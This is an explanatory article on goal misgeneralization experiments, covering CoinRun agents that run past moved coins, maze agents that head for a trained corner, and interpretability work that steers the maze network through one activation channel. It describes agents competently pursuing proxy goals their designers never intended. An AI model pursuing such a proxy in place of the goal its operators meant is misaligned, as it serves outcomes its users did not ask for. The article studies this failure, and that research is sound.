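# Goal misgeneralization experiments and what agents keep from features that stay constant in training

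## What do these experiments test, and how?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure that can appear when a trained AI system meets situations unlike those it trained in. The system stays skilled, but its behaviour serves an outcome other than the one its designers rewarded. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using small video games. In the best known game, a coin lay at the right-hand end of every level during training, and the researchers then moved it elsewhere. They also built a maze where a piece of cheese was always in the same corner during training, and another with keys and locked chests, where chests were plentiful during training and keys were plentiful afterwards. The experiments were modest in scale, with each training run taking about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

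### One agent in one game

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the coin game, CoinRun. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. The game's documentation, *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, lists the obstacles between them as saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms. At each timestep the agent receives an observation, which is the current screen image, and produces an action, such as running right or jumping. The agent's policy is the function that turns observations into actions. It gives each possible action a probability,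 and the game carries out one drawn at random with those probabilities. An episode is one attempt at a level, from the start until the character reaches the coin or dies. The agent receives a fixed reward for touching the coin and no other reward.

Training aims at the expected discounted sum of rewards,

$$V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at timestep $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Koch and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.999. A coin worth 1 then counts for about 0.90 if the agent reaches it after 100 timesteps and about 0.50 after 700, so a policy that dawdles scores worse than one that hurries.

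CoinRun is one of 16 games with program-generated levels in Procgen, a set that OpenAI researchers presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The generator varies the layout, artwork and object positions, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few levels and has to learn skills that carry over to new ones. However, the standard CoinRun generator always puts the coin at the end of the level.

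Koch and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The network has two outputs, called the actor and the critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much discounted reward is still to come from the current screen. The coin is the only reward in CoinRun, so the critic in effect estimates the chance of finishing the level, discounted for delay, as *Understanding RL Vision* explains.

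PPO alternates between playing and updating. The current policy plays for a while and the algorithm records every observation, action and reward. It then compares what followed each action with the critic's estimate. The difference is the action's advantage, $\hat{A}_t$, which is positive when things went better than the critic had predicted. The update makes actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely, and it moves the critic's estimates towards the rewards that actually came. For the actor, the quantity to maximize is

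$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights, and $\rho_t(\theta)$ is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's. Koch and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. If a jump had probability 0.30 and turned out well, the formula gives no extra credit for raising that probability above 0.36 in the same round, which keeps one lucky episode from changing the policy too much. Clipping removes the incentive for a larger change but doesn't prevent one, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes.

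Reward enters this procedure only as a number attached to what the agent did. The formula doesn't record why the number was high, such as whether the character touched a coin or reached a wall. The critic never picks an action, so the actor and critic can learn different things. After training, the weights stay fixed, and researchers use reward only to measure performance. The agent in CoinRun no longer receives it.

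### Levels that cannot tell two goals apart

"Goal" here describes behaviour. Koch and colleagues use the word in the sense of the *intentional stance*, an idea from the philosophy of mind. On this view, a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it will do. They do not assume that the network contains an explicit representation of the goal.

The intended goal is the outcome the designers reward, which here is reaching the coin. A proxy goal is a different outcome, such as reaching the right-hand end of the level, that an agent can pursue in training and earn nearly the same reward. The table shows five imaginary levels, with a reward of 1 for the coin and no discounting. The last two columns give the reward a skilled player would collect by pursuing each goal.

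| Level | Hazards | Position of the coin | Player heads for the coin | Player heads for the right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | one saw | right end | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (training) | two chasms | right end | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (training) | a pacing enemy and a saw | right end | 1 | 1 |
| 4 (training) | a chasm and two enemies | right end | 1 | 1 |
| 5 (test) | one saw and one chasm | high ledge, halfway along | 1 | 0 |

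In levels 1 to 4 the two players press the same buttons on the same screens and collect the same rewards, so any score that a training algorithm computes from those rewards is equal for both. Training on more levels of the same kind, even the hundred thousand that Koch and colleagues used, keeps the scores equal because each level adds the same amount to both totals. The variety in the hazards forces the agent to learn to jump and dodge in general, but it doesn't separate the coin from the wall.

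Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, put this in a definition. Write $R$ for the intended goal and $\tilde{R}$ for the proxy goal, both as reward functions, and $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for what policy $\pi$ earns under $R$ in level $\theta$ (in their notation $\theta$ is a level and has nothing to do with network weights). A level is *non-distinguishing* if

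$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta)\ \subseteq\ \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

which means that every policy that is perfect for the proxy goal is also perfect for the intended one. Such a level can never penalize perfect pursuit of the proxy. Level 5 is a distinguishing level, because there a policy can serve the proxy goal perfectly and lose reward under the intended goal.

Machine learning researchers use the term underspecification for cases where several policies fit the training data equally well. According to Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) in *Goal Misgeneralization*, which policy training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random starting values of the weights, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to find some solutions before others.

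Even when the training data show what the reward is for, training may produce an agent that pursues something else. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that the reward is for the lamp. The timing of the reward shows that it depends on the lamp rather than the button press. But an agent that maximizes button presses behaves exactly like one that maximizes lamplight, and because training selects on behaviour, it can produce either one.

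One could object that the experiments are rigged, because the designers make two goals indistinguishable and then expect the agent to pick the one they had in mind. Koch and colleagues grant that this expectation may seem unreasonable, but reply that they want to expose this very difficulty, since complex environments are full of proxies that track the reward in training and may stop doing so later. The reply seems right, but it also means that the ambiguity alone is not a finding, since a table with four rows is enough to show that it exists. An experiment can show which of the equally good solutions a real network learns, and how firmly.

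### Separating the goals at test time

In each experiment, researchers train an agent in levels where the intended goal and some proxy goal lead to the same behavior. They then fix the agent's weights and observe it in levels where the two goals lead to different behavior. This change of levels is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in testing or use.

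In level 5, the agent might reach the coin. It might instead fall into the chasm or get stuck, which would be a capability failure because it no longer acts competently towards any goal. Or it might clear the saw and the chasm, pass below the coin and reach the right-hand end, which would be goal misgeneralization. That last outcome is recognizable only if the agent's skills still work in the test levels, so Koch and colleagues drew the CoinRun test levels from the same kind of generator, kept the coin within reach and changed only its position. In their conference slides for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues illustrate capability failure with a cruder change, altering the contrast of the image the agent receives.

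An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that stops functioning. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had trained alongside an expert bot that did so. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and accumulated negative reward, although doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. They also define goal misgeneralization more strictly than Koch and colleagues do, requiring that the agent have the capabilities the intended goal would require in the new setting. An agent that runs past a coin because it cannot reach it would not qualify.

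Deciding that an agent is "pursuing" something involves judgement, which Koch and colleagues try to replace with a calculation in the published version of their work. They compare how probable the agent's path is if it is pursuing some goal with how probable the path is if it only follows fixed reactions to what is in front of it. In a toy grid world, the calculation gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed for a path that went to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random. But the researchers had scripted those paths themselves, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For the games, the evidence is what the agents visibly did and how often.

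### Why a correct reward does not prevent this

Goal misgeneralization differs from reward misspecification, in which the designers write down the wrong reward. If the designers had rewarded the CoinRun agent for distance travelled to the right, an agent that ran past the coin would be doing what it was rewarded for, and the mistake would be theirs. In the real experiment, the agent earned reward only for reaching the coin, in both training and testing, so the reward was correct.

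Unwanted behaviour scores highly under a misspecified reward, whereas in goal misgeneralization it scores poorly, as Koch and colleagues point out, because the agent is pursuing something else. Rewriting the reward for the coin would therefore not have helped. Training lacked a level in which pursuing the wrong goal lowered the score. Real systems can have both faults at once, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes after using CoinRun to explain the difference.

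### Where the designs came from

The idea began as theory. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues asked what happens when training produces a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer and warned that its objective might match the reward in training but not elsewhere. In their example, which resembles the later experiments, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, then enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. It might go to the doors, go to anything red, or fail altogether.

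Evan Hubinger soon turned the illustration into a research proposal. *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* suggests training an agent in an environment where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then testing it where they differ to see which it follows. A more detailed proposal followed in September 2019 (the later paper's bibliography gives 2020), using mazes in which a green arrow was always beside the exit during training but elsewhere during the test. Within days, Matthew Barnett proposed the keys-and-chests game. He was thinking of human evolution, which gave people a craving for calories that helped them when food was scarce but harms them now that it is plentiful.

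Koch and colleagues, who met through a research programme called AI Safety Camp, built versions of both games from Procgen environments. CoinRun was the idea of Lee Sharkey, a member of the group. Their 2021 preprint used the term "objective robustness" failures. The revised paper, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022 with Lauro Langosco as first author, instead used "goal misgeneralization", a term Rohin Shah had suggested. By then the work had also moved away from its origins in mesa-optimization, which the paper states it does not demonstrate. Its definition of failure does not require the network to perform a search.

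Many readers have concluded from these games that an agent comes to pursue whatever never varied while it was learning. A constant feature is one that keeps the same relation to reward in every training level. The right-hand end of a CoinRun level is a spurious constant, meaning a constant feature that the designers never meant as the goal. But the coin was also constant, since it was present in all four training rows of the table and touching it always brought the reward. Does an agent's goal settle on whatever stayed constant in training, and if so, on which constant feature?

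## What did the CoinRun agent learn when the coin was always at the end of the level?

Langosco and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million timesteps, or about 2,000 timesteps per level. The coin, worth a reward of 10, was always beside the wall at the right end of the level, and touching it ended the episode. Training therefore included almost no situations in which the character had reached the wall and still had something to do.

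The network had no memory and received one screen image at a time. Its convolutional layers, which respond to visual patterns, extracted features from the image and passed them to both the actor and the critic.

In test levels where the coin was placed at random, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped over chasms, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Training runs that started from different random weights produced the same behaviour.

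Other agents have behaved the same way. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), the forum post that announced the experiments, reports a test of the published agent analysed in *Understanding RL Vision*. That agent also ran past coins that were out of their usual place, although the earlier analysis had found a feature in its network that responded to coins. Shah and colleagues used a network with memory, a different training algorithm (V-MPO) and just under 100 million training levels. They averaged over ten training runs and again found that the agent headed for the end. Training on a thousand times as many levels made no difference, as one would expect if reaching the coin and reaching the end coincide in every extra level.

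### How many coins would a blind player collect?

Because many coins lie on the way to the right-hand end of the level, an agent that ignores the coin will still collect it quite often, so the score means little without a comparison.

Langosco and colleagues counted a test episode as goal misgeneralization when the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level. They then calculated how often this would happen with a policy that acts as if the coin were invisible and collects it only by accident. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level failed in this way somewhat less often than that policy would.

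They report this gap without explaining it. Seeing a coin may still weakly influence the policy, because the character had to touch one at the end of each training level. The gap could also come partly from how outcomes were counted. An agent that dies on the way neither collects the coin nor reaches the end, so more deaths would lower the rate of misgeneralization, just as collecting more coins would.

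Shah and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by testing their trained agent with the coin visible and again with it invisible. The agent's skills were the same in both conditions, so any difference in reward had to come from seeing the coin. The average reward was nearly identical, so for their agent, at least, seeing the coin had almost no effect on reward.

The most precise figures come from *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023). The researchers repeated the original training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% for their baseline, a simple program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down.

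With 50,000 levels, chance differences in which levels were drawn would shift a rate like this by only about 0.4 percentage points either way, so the gap of 3.63 points is probably real. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent bumped into more coins simply because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. They found it running past coins. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin still on the screen behind it.

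The random program used as a baseline differs from the trained agent in skill as well as in any response to coins, so comparing the two cannot prove this interpretation. The invisible-coin result supports it, though, because skill could not differ in that comparison and the gap almost disappeared.

| Study | Training levels | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | 100,000 | A policy for which the coin is invisible | The agent missed the coin and reached the end somewhat less often than the blind policy would |
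| Shah and colleagues | Just under 100 million | The same agent with the coin hidden | Nearly identical reward |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 100,000 | A program that moves right at random | 59.13% of coins against 55.50% |

The score of an agent that does go after the coin is also a better benchmark for the 59.13% than a perfect score. The same researchers used their method, ACE, to produce such an agent, and it scored 71.70%. The standard agent's improvement over the random program was less than a quarter of the coin-seeking agent's.

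### The critic's wall and the actor's direction

An agent that ignores the coin may have learned to head for the wall, for the end of the level, or simply to the right. Langosco and colleagues mention "a tall, left-facing wall" as one possible target, and they tested the critic and the actor separately to narrow down the possibilities.

One test compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. If the critic had tracked the coin, its estimates should have risen whenever a coin appeared and stayed low at an end wall with no coin beside it.

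The researchers also calculated how much the critic's value estimate would change if each pixel changed slightly. The estimate was at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin. This evidence is weaker because the sign of the effect is hard to interpret (a dangerous saw can appear to raise the value). They acknowledge that the coin might still affect the estimate somewhat.

To test the actor, the researchers let the character walk through the end wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around timestep 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall, roughly where the coin lay during training. An agent heading for the position with the highest estimate would have stopped at the wall or come back after passing it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right through it every time.

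The network had thus learned two different proxies for the coin, both of which stayed constant in training. Its critic responded to the wall at the end of the level, and its actor to the rightward direction. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's target a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" because the wall was already a proxy for the coin. Since the actor and critic can learn different targets, even a perfect critic would not guarantee that the actor pursues the coin.

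The critic's result is more secure than the result from the permeable wall. Running through the wall fits "move right" better than "go to the wall", but training episodes ended on arrival, so no agent had ever practised stopping at a wall. A policy that had learned to run towards walls, but not what to do on reaching one, might also run straight through. The 114 crossings show how reliably the trained agent did this, but not how it would have behaved if it had learned that arriving somewhere can end a task. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2025, still describes the learned goal as going to the end of the level, which fits the ordinary test levels but fits poorly with an agent that keeps running past the end.

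The actor and the critic may have learned different things because they have different jobs. The critic predicts reward. The end wall is a very good predictor of reward, because when it comes into view most of the hazards are behind the character and the reward is a few steps away. It is also much larger on the screen than the coin. The actor chooses which button to press, and on most screens in a left-to-right game the correct button involves moving right, whether or not a wall is in view. jbkjr and Langosco similarly hypothesize that training favoured moving right because that policy is simple to express in terms of actions.

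Later work on the same family of games found that actors and critics do tend to extract different information. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on Procgen, with the actor and critic either sharing one set of visual layers or having a set each. They then measured the mutual information between the layers' output and various other quantities, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The table shows how separating the layers changed these measurements.

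| Information in the layers' output | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| How much reward is still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one screen to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two screens followed each other | −96% | +324% |

In their theory, the best representation for each output is the smallest set of internal states that still allows the best possible performance. In their example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The actor needs only two internal states, one for each action, however many kinds of part there are. If the same reasoning applies to CoinRun, an actor could use the same internal state for screens with and without a coin whenever running right is the best action in both, and it would lose almost no performance in training levels.

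Garcin and colleagues did not move any coins, and the actor and critic in the original experiment shared their visual layers, which left them less room to specialize. So the study makes the mismatch unsurprising without demonstrating its cause. It also contains a result that bears on constant features in general. If $L$ is the set of training levels and $Z_A$ is the output of the actor's layers, then

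$$\text{reward in training levels} - \text{reward in all levels}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z_A;L)},$$

where the rewards are averages, $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $D$ is a constant that limits how large the rewards can be, and $I(Z_A;L)$ is the information that the actor's layers carry about which training level the agent is in. An actor that carries no such information should do as well in new levels as in old ones.

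However, "all levels" here means levels from the same generator, and the CoinRun generator always puts the coin by the wall. Moving right works in every one of those levels without the agent knowing which level it is in, so by this measure the policy generalizes perfectly. The coin and the rightward direction are both common to all levels, so a method that pushes an actor towards common features would not favor the coin over the direction.

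The coin, the wall and the direction were all constant in training, but the critic responded to the wall, the actor followed the direction, and neither gave the coin much weight. These results are a problem for the simple claim that an agent's goal becomes whatever never changed in training.

### Whether the network registers the coin at all

An agent might run past a coin because its network doesn't distinguish coins from the background, or because the network detects the coin but this doesn't affect the agent's choices. Redirecting the agent towards coins should be easier if its network already detects them.

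jbkjr and Langosco looked for the coin with the tools of *Understanding RL Vision*. In ordinary levels those tools had found one feature that clearly responded to coins. In levels with moved coins, several features responded to coins together with saws or coloured ground, and none seemed to detect a coin regardless of its surroundings. They judged the results somewhat inconclusive.

Jacob Hilton, the lead author of *Understanding RL Vision*, commented on the post with reasons for caution. The network had trained on the original CoinRun, but the test levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks some grey squares in the top left of the screen, so the coin's position was not the only unfamiliar thing in the images. The researchers had also used the new levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure how those features affected the value estimate, so they could have missed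 a coin feature with a weak effect when choosing. Hilton suggested choosing the features in ordinary levels and measuring their effect in the new ones. He noted that a smaller effect in the new levels could mean either that the coin feature was less active or that it was just as active but contributed less to the critic's estimate.

The comparison of 950 images uses only the critic's final output, so it avoids the problem of choosing features but can't show whether the network detects the coin in an earlier layer.

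In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one PPO agent with the coin always at the end of the level and a second, expert agent with the coin in random places. They ran the first agent in levels with randomly placed coins and let the expert choose the action whenever the first agent seemed uncertain. One measure of uncertainty was how evenly the agent's probabilities were spread over the possible actions.

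A coin in the middle of a level rarely raised the agent's uncertainty, despite hopes that it would. The agent's uncertainty rose mostly at the far right wall, after it had already passed the coin. Calling in the expert at random moments worked better than calling it in when the agent was uncertain, probably because random timing brought the expert in earlier in the level.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the random-coin levels to decide when to call the expert. The first received the raw screen image and called the expert on 11.4% of timesteps with a coin present and never without one. The second received only the output of the first agent's next-to-last layer. It called the expert on 6.1% of timesteps with a coin present and 13.4% without one, and its calls clustered near ledges. Coins often lay on ledges in those levels, so calling for help there makes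 sense for a program that has no information about coins.

They conclude that the agent's internal state seems not to represent the coin at all. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the next-to-last layer contains little usable information about the coin. A program that learns by trial and error may fail to pick up faint information, and earlier layers may detect coins while later layers discard the result. That would reconcile the study with the coin-related features in the 2021 analysis, which came from a different agent. A direct test would be to train a simple classifier on each layer to predict whether a coin is on the screen.

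### A habit or a goal?

One can accept all these results and still deny that the agent has a goal, in which case no goal misgeneralized. A policy that presses "right" on nearly every screen and jumps when something is in the way looks like a habit. The permeable wall gives this view some support, since an agent whose goal was to reach the end of the level had no obvious reason to leave once it got there.

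In a comment on the original post, Hilton said he had no doubt that the agent was "best described as trying to get to the end of the level" rather than the coin. His judgement on that choice carries weight because he had studied the inside of such an agent. But it doesn't resolve the sceptic's doubt about whether "trying" is the right word for either.

The published paper's answer is a definition built on its comparison of path probabilities, which Langosco and colleagues adapted from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. A device is a system described by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent, in this special sense, is a system described by what it optimizes, such as "reach the blue balloon". Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, meaning the path that the system actually took. Its probability under each description is

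$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The sum on the left runs over possible goals $R$, each written as a reward function. Each term is the probability that a system pursuing that goal would produce the path, multiplied by $\eta(R)$, the probability assigned to the goal before seeing any behaviour. The sum on the right does the same for possible rules $d$. Each sum is called a mixture because it combines many hypotheses into one prediction. Under this definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the test and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

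If agent and device are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,a-d}},$$

where now $a=-\log p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ and $d=-\log p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. A smaller value of $a$ or $d$ means a better prediction.

The paper works this out for the scripted paths in its 20-by-20 toy grid. Any accessible square could be the goal, and a system pursuing a goal usually took a best step towards it but sometimes took a different one. A device reacted only to the kind of cell in front of it. For a path that went straight to the goal in its usual place, $a$ was 5.7 and $d$ was 20.8, so the probability of an agent is $1/(1+e^{-15.1})$, which is above 0.9999. For a path that mostly wandered at random, $a$ was 72 and $d$ was 69, which gives $1/(1+e^{3})$,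 or about 0.047. The paper gives 0.0674, and the rounding of 72 and 69 to whole numbers is enough to explain the difference. For the path that imitated goal misgeneralization by going to the goal's old position, $a$ was 14.1 and $d$ was 30, so it also came out as an agent.

Nobody has run the calculation on the CoinRun agent, so it doesn't settle the dispute. The result is hard to predict because two of the examples in Orseau and colleagues suggest opposite answers.

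In their grid world, a system that followed the walls was classified as a device with near certainty. One short rule about turning predicted its path much better than any of the available goals, though an observer might have said that it wanted to avoid walls. "Run right, and jump if blocked" is a rule of the same kind. By contrast, they also consider the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead. It is entirely reactive, but a full description of its reactions would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts well. An agent that times its jumps around saws and pacing enemies, working only from pixels, is somewhat similar.

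The verdict would depend on which rules and goals the observer counts as simple. "Move right" can appear in both mixtures, as a rule about buttons and as a goal that rewards distance travelled. On open ground the two predict the same path, so the result mostly reflects the observer's starting assumptions. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about the thermostat, which one can describe equally briefly as a rule or as a goal.

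Shah and colleagues avoid the problem with a definition that requires no inner goal. A system's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* in some setting if the system performs the corresponding task well there without further training. A system is *capable* of a task if a little tuning would make it perform the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Goal misgeneralization then requires that, in the test setting,

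1. the system has the capabilities that the intended goal demands,
2. its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
3. its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

A habit of moving right qualifies if it reliably brings the character to the end of the level.

CoinRun meets these conditions fairly well. The agent earned low scores when the coin was in the middle of the level, but it still reached the end competently. The condition on capability is harder to check, but the ACE experiment offers some evidence. After ACE identified the coin as a possible goal, Armstrong and colleagues needed only another 100,000 timesteps of training to produce the agent that sought it, compared with 200 million for the original training. This suggests that the original agent already had most of the skills needed to reach coins.

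The sceptic's objection is true, but the experiment still shows goal misgeneralization as Shah and colleagues use "goal", because the term includes habits that competently produce the wrong outcome. With this definition, though, we can predict less about what the agent will do. We know that it reliably reached the right-hand end in these levels, but not whether it would take a detour to get there if the direct way were closed.

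Later attempts to measure goal-directedness have not settled that question. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) treats the difference between an agent and a device as a matter of degree. For a given goal, it constructs policies ranging from incompetent to excellent, each as random as possible while still achieving a given level of success. A system's score depends on how well the best-fitting policy predicts its behavior. The score is meant to reflect how likely it is that the system achieved the goal by accident. The invisible-coin comparison is a rough version of the same test, and by that standard nearly all of the CoinRun agent's success at collecting moved coins was accidental.

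*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) sets a more demanding standard: a goal-directed policy has to adapt to new circumstances, and probably has to select actions by their consequences. The CoinRun agent adapts to new arrangements of hazards, but the experiments don't show that it selects actions by their consequences.

A level where the only route to the right-hand end first led some distance to the left could test whether the agent had learned to move right or to reach the end. An agent that had only learned to move right would get stuck, while one with the goal of reaching the end would turn back and go round. Agents rarely face that choice in CoinRun, where levels run from left to right, but in a maze they face it at almost every junction.

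## Did the maze agent forget the cheese, or keep both the cheese and the corner?

In the maze game, a mouse starts at the bottom left and is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. The standard Procgen generator puts the cheese at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues changed it to put the cheese in the top right corner of every training maze, then tested the agent with the cheese anywhere in the maze. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

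To reach the corner in maze after maze, the agent has to respond to the walls, and its route often leads left or down for a while. A habit of pressing one button can't explain that, though it might explain the agent's behavior in CoinRun. It makes more sense to say that the maze agent was heading for a place.

Alex Turner, who examined the same network in 2023, found that the cheese didn't affect its decisions. He attributes this to training, where the way to the corner was always the way to the cheese, so the cheese never mattered to any decision. "Forgot" may be the wrong word, since nothing shows that this network ever sought cheese. It might still detect the cheese in one of its layers without using it, but we can't tell from its behaviour.

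### A sister network with a less predictable cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks, one for each $n$ from 1 to 15, on mazes where the cheese lay on a random open square among the $n \times n$ squares at the top right. The fixed-corner network is the one with $n=1$. The number of levels, the length of training and the size of the reward were the same as in CoinRun. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of the network with $n=5$.

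This 5×5 network was trained on a different problem, in which walking to the corner square earned nothing unless the cheese was there or on the way. The mouse therefore had to use the cheese itself to guide its last few steps. Two simple policies would have earned full reward: going to the cheese wherever it is, or going to the top right region and looking for the cheese there. Only the first policy would lead the mouse to cheese outside that region.

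With the 5×5 network, the mouse went to the cheese in some mazes. In others it passed the turn towards it and continued towards the corner, and in a few it ended up somewhere else.

To find out what made the difference, Mini and colleagues ran the agent once in each of 10,000 sampled mazes. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. The paths to the cheese and the corner therefore start out the same and split only once, at what the researchers call the *decision square*. They discarded mazes without a decision square, such as those where the cheese lies on the way to the corner, and mazes where the cheese was inside the 5×5 training region. That left 5,239 mazes.

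This filter removes the accidental successes that made the CoinRun scores hard to interpret, because a mouse that walks straight to the corner in these mazes never touches the cheese. The agent still reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, so this network had not forgotten it.

Always predicting "cheese" would thus be right 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues tried to do better with logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability:

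$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+b_3x_3)}}.$$

Here $x_1$ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner, $x_2$ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and $x_3$ is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The fitted weights $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ were all negative, so greater distances made the mouse less likely to get the cheese. The formula was right in 82.4% of the mazes that the researchers kept out of the fitting, which removes more than a third of the errors.

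The researchers had started with eleven measurements, many of which overlap heavily. They kept these three because the signs of their weights stayed the same over 2,000 random splits of the data, and they warn against reading much into the size of the weights. Leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner reduces accuracy the most, to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other two lowers it by less than one percentage point.

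The effect of the cheese's distance from the corner is also the hardest to explain if the agent pursues only cheese. A longer walk gives the mouse more chances to go astray, but for walks of the same length, that distance shouldn't matter. It would matter if something kept pulling the mouse towards the corner.

Mini and colleagues also conclude that the cheese attracts the mouse by being visually close, because straight-line distance from the decision square helped the prediction even though only the number of steps affects the discounted reward. This conclusion is less secure because the two distances are strongly correlated (0.886) and the result varied between networks. When the researchers repeated the analysis on the 13 networks with $n$ from 3 to 15, the weight for straight-line distance from the decision square was zero or positive in four, while the weights for the other two measurements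 were negative in all 13.

### Following the cheese through the network

A more mundane explanation for the role of the corner is that the 5×5 network might fail to detect cheese elsewhere, because it was trained only on mazes with cheese near the top right.

Mini and colleagues looked for signs of the cheese about halfway through the network's 15 convolutional layers, where the output consists of 128 *channels*. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of numbers, called activations, laid out like a coarse map of the screen. When the researchers moved the cheese, the pattern of activations in eleven channels moved with it. In channel 55, for example, the positive values were where the cheese was. So at least at this depth, the network still registered cheese in unfamiliar places.

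A channel can track something without affecting what the agent does, so the researchers next tampered with the eleven channels. Suppose the mouse is in maze A. The researchers run the network on maze B, which has different walls, and record the eleven channels. They then run the network on maze A with the recorded values in place of the real ones. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the mouse should behave as before when both mazes have their cheese in the same place. When maze B has its cheese somewhere else, the mouse should behave as though the cheese in maze A had moved there.

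Over 200 mazes, replacing these channels' values with values from mazes with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The gap shows that the network uses these channels to find the cheese. The 40% shouldn't be expected to approach 100%, because the new position often requires the same turn as the old one. The 11% is harder to explain, since it should be near zero if the channels carried only the position of the cheese.

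In a broader version of the test, the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. As a control, they replaced eleven other channels chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese mattered only for the tracking channels. However, replacing these channels disturbed behaviour more than the control did even when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues concede that this result is weaker than they would expect if the channels depended on the cheese alone. They suggest that they may have picked channels that strongly influence the agent's actions regardless of the cheese.

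### Steering the mouse with one number

In the study's best-known experiment, the researchers chose a spot in the maze, set the matching activation in channel 55 to 5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often walked to that spot and ignored the real cheese.

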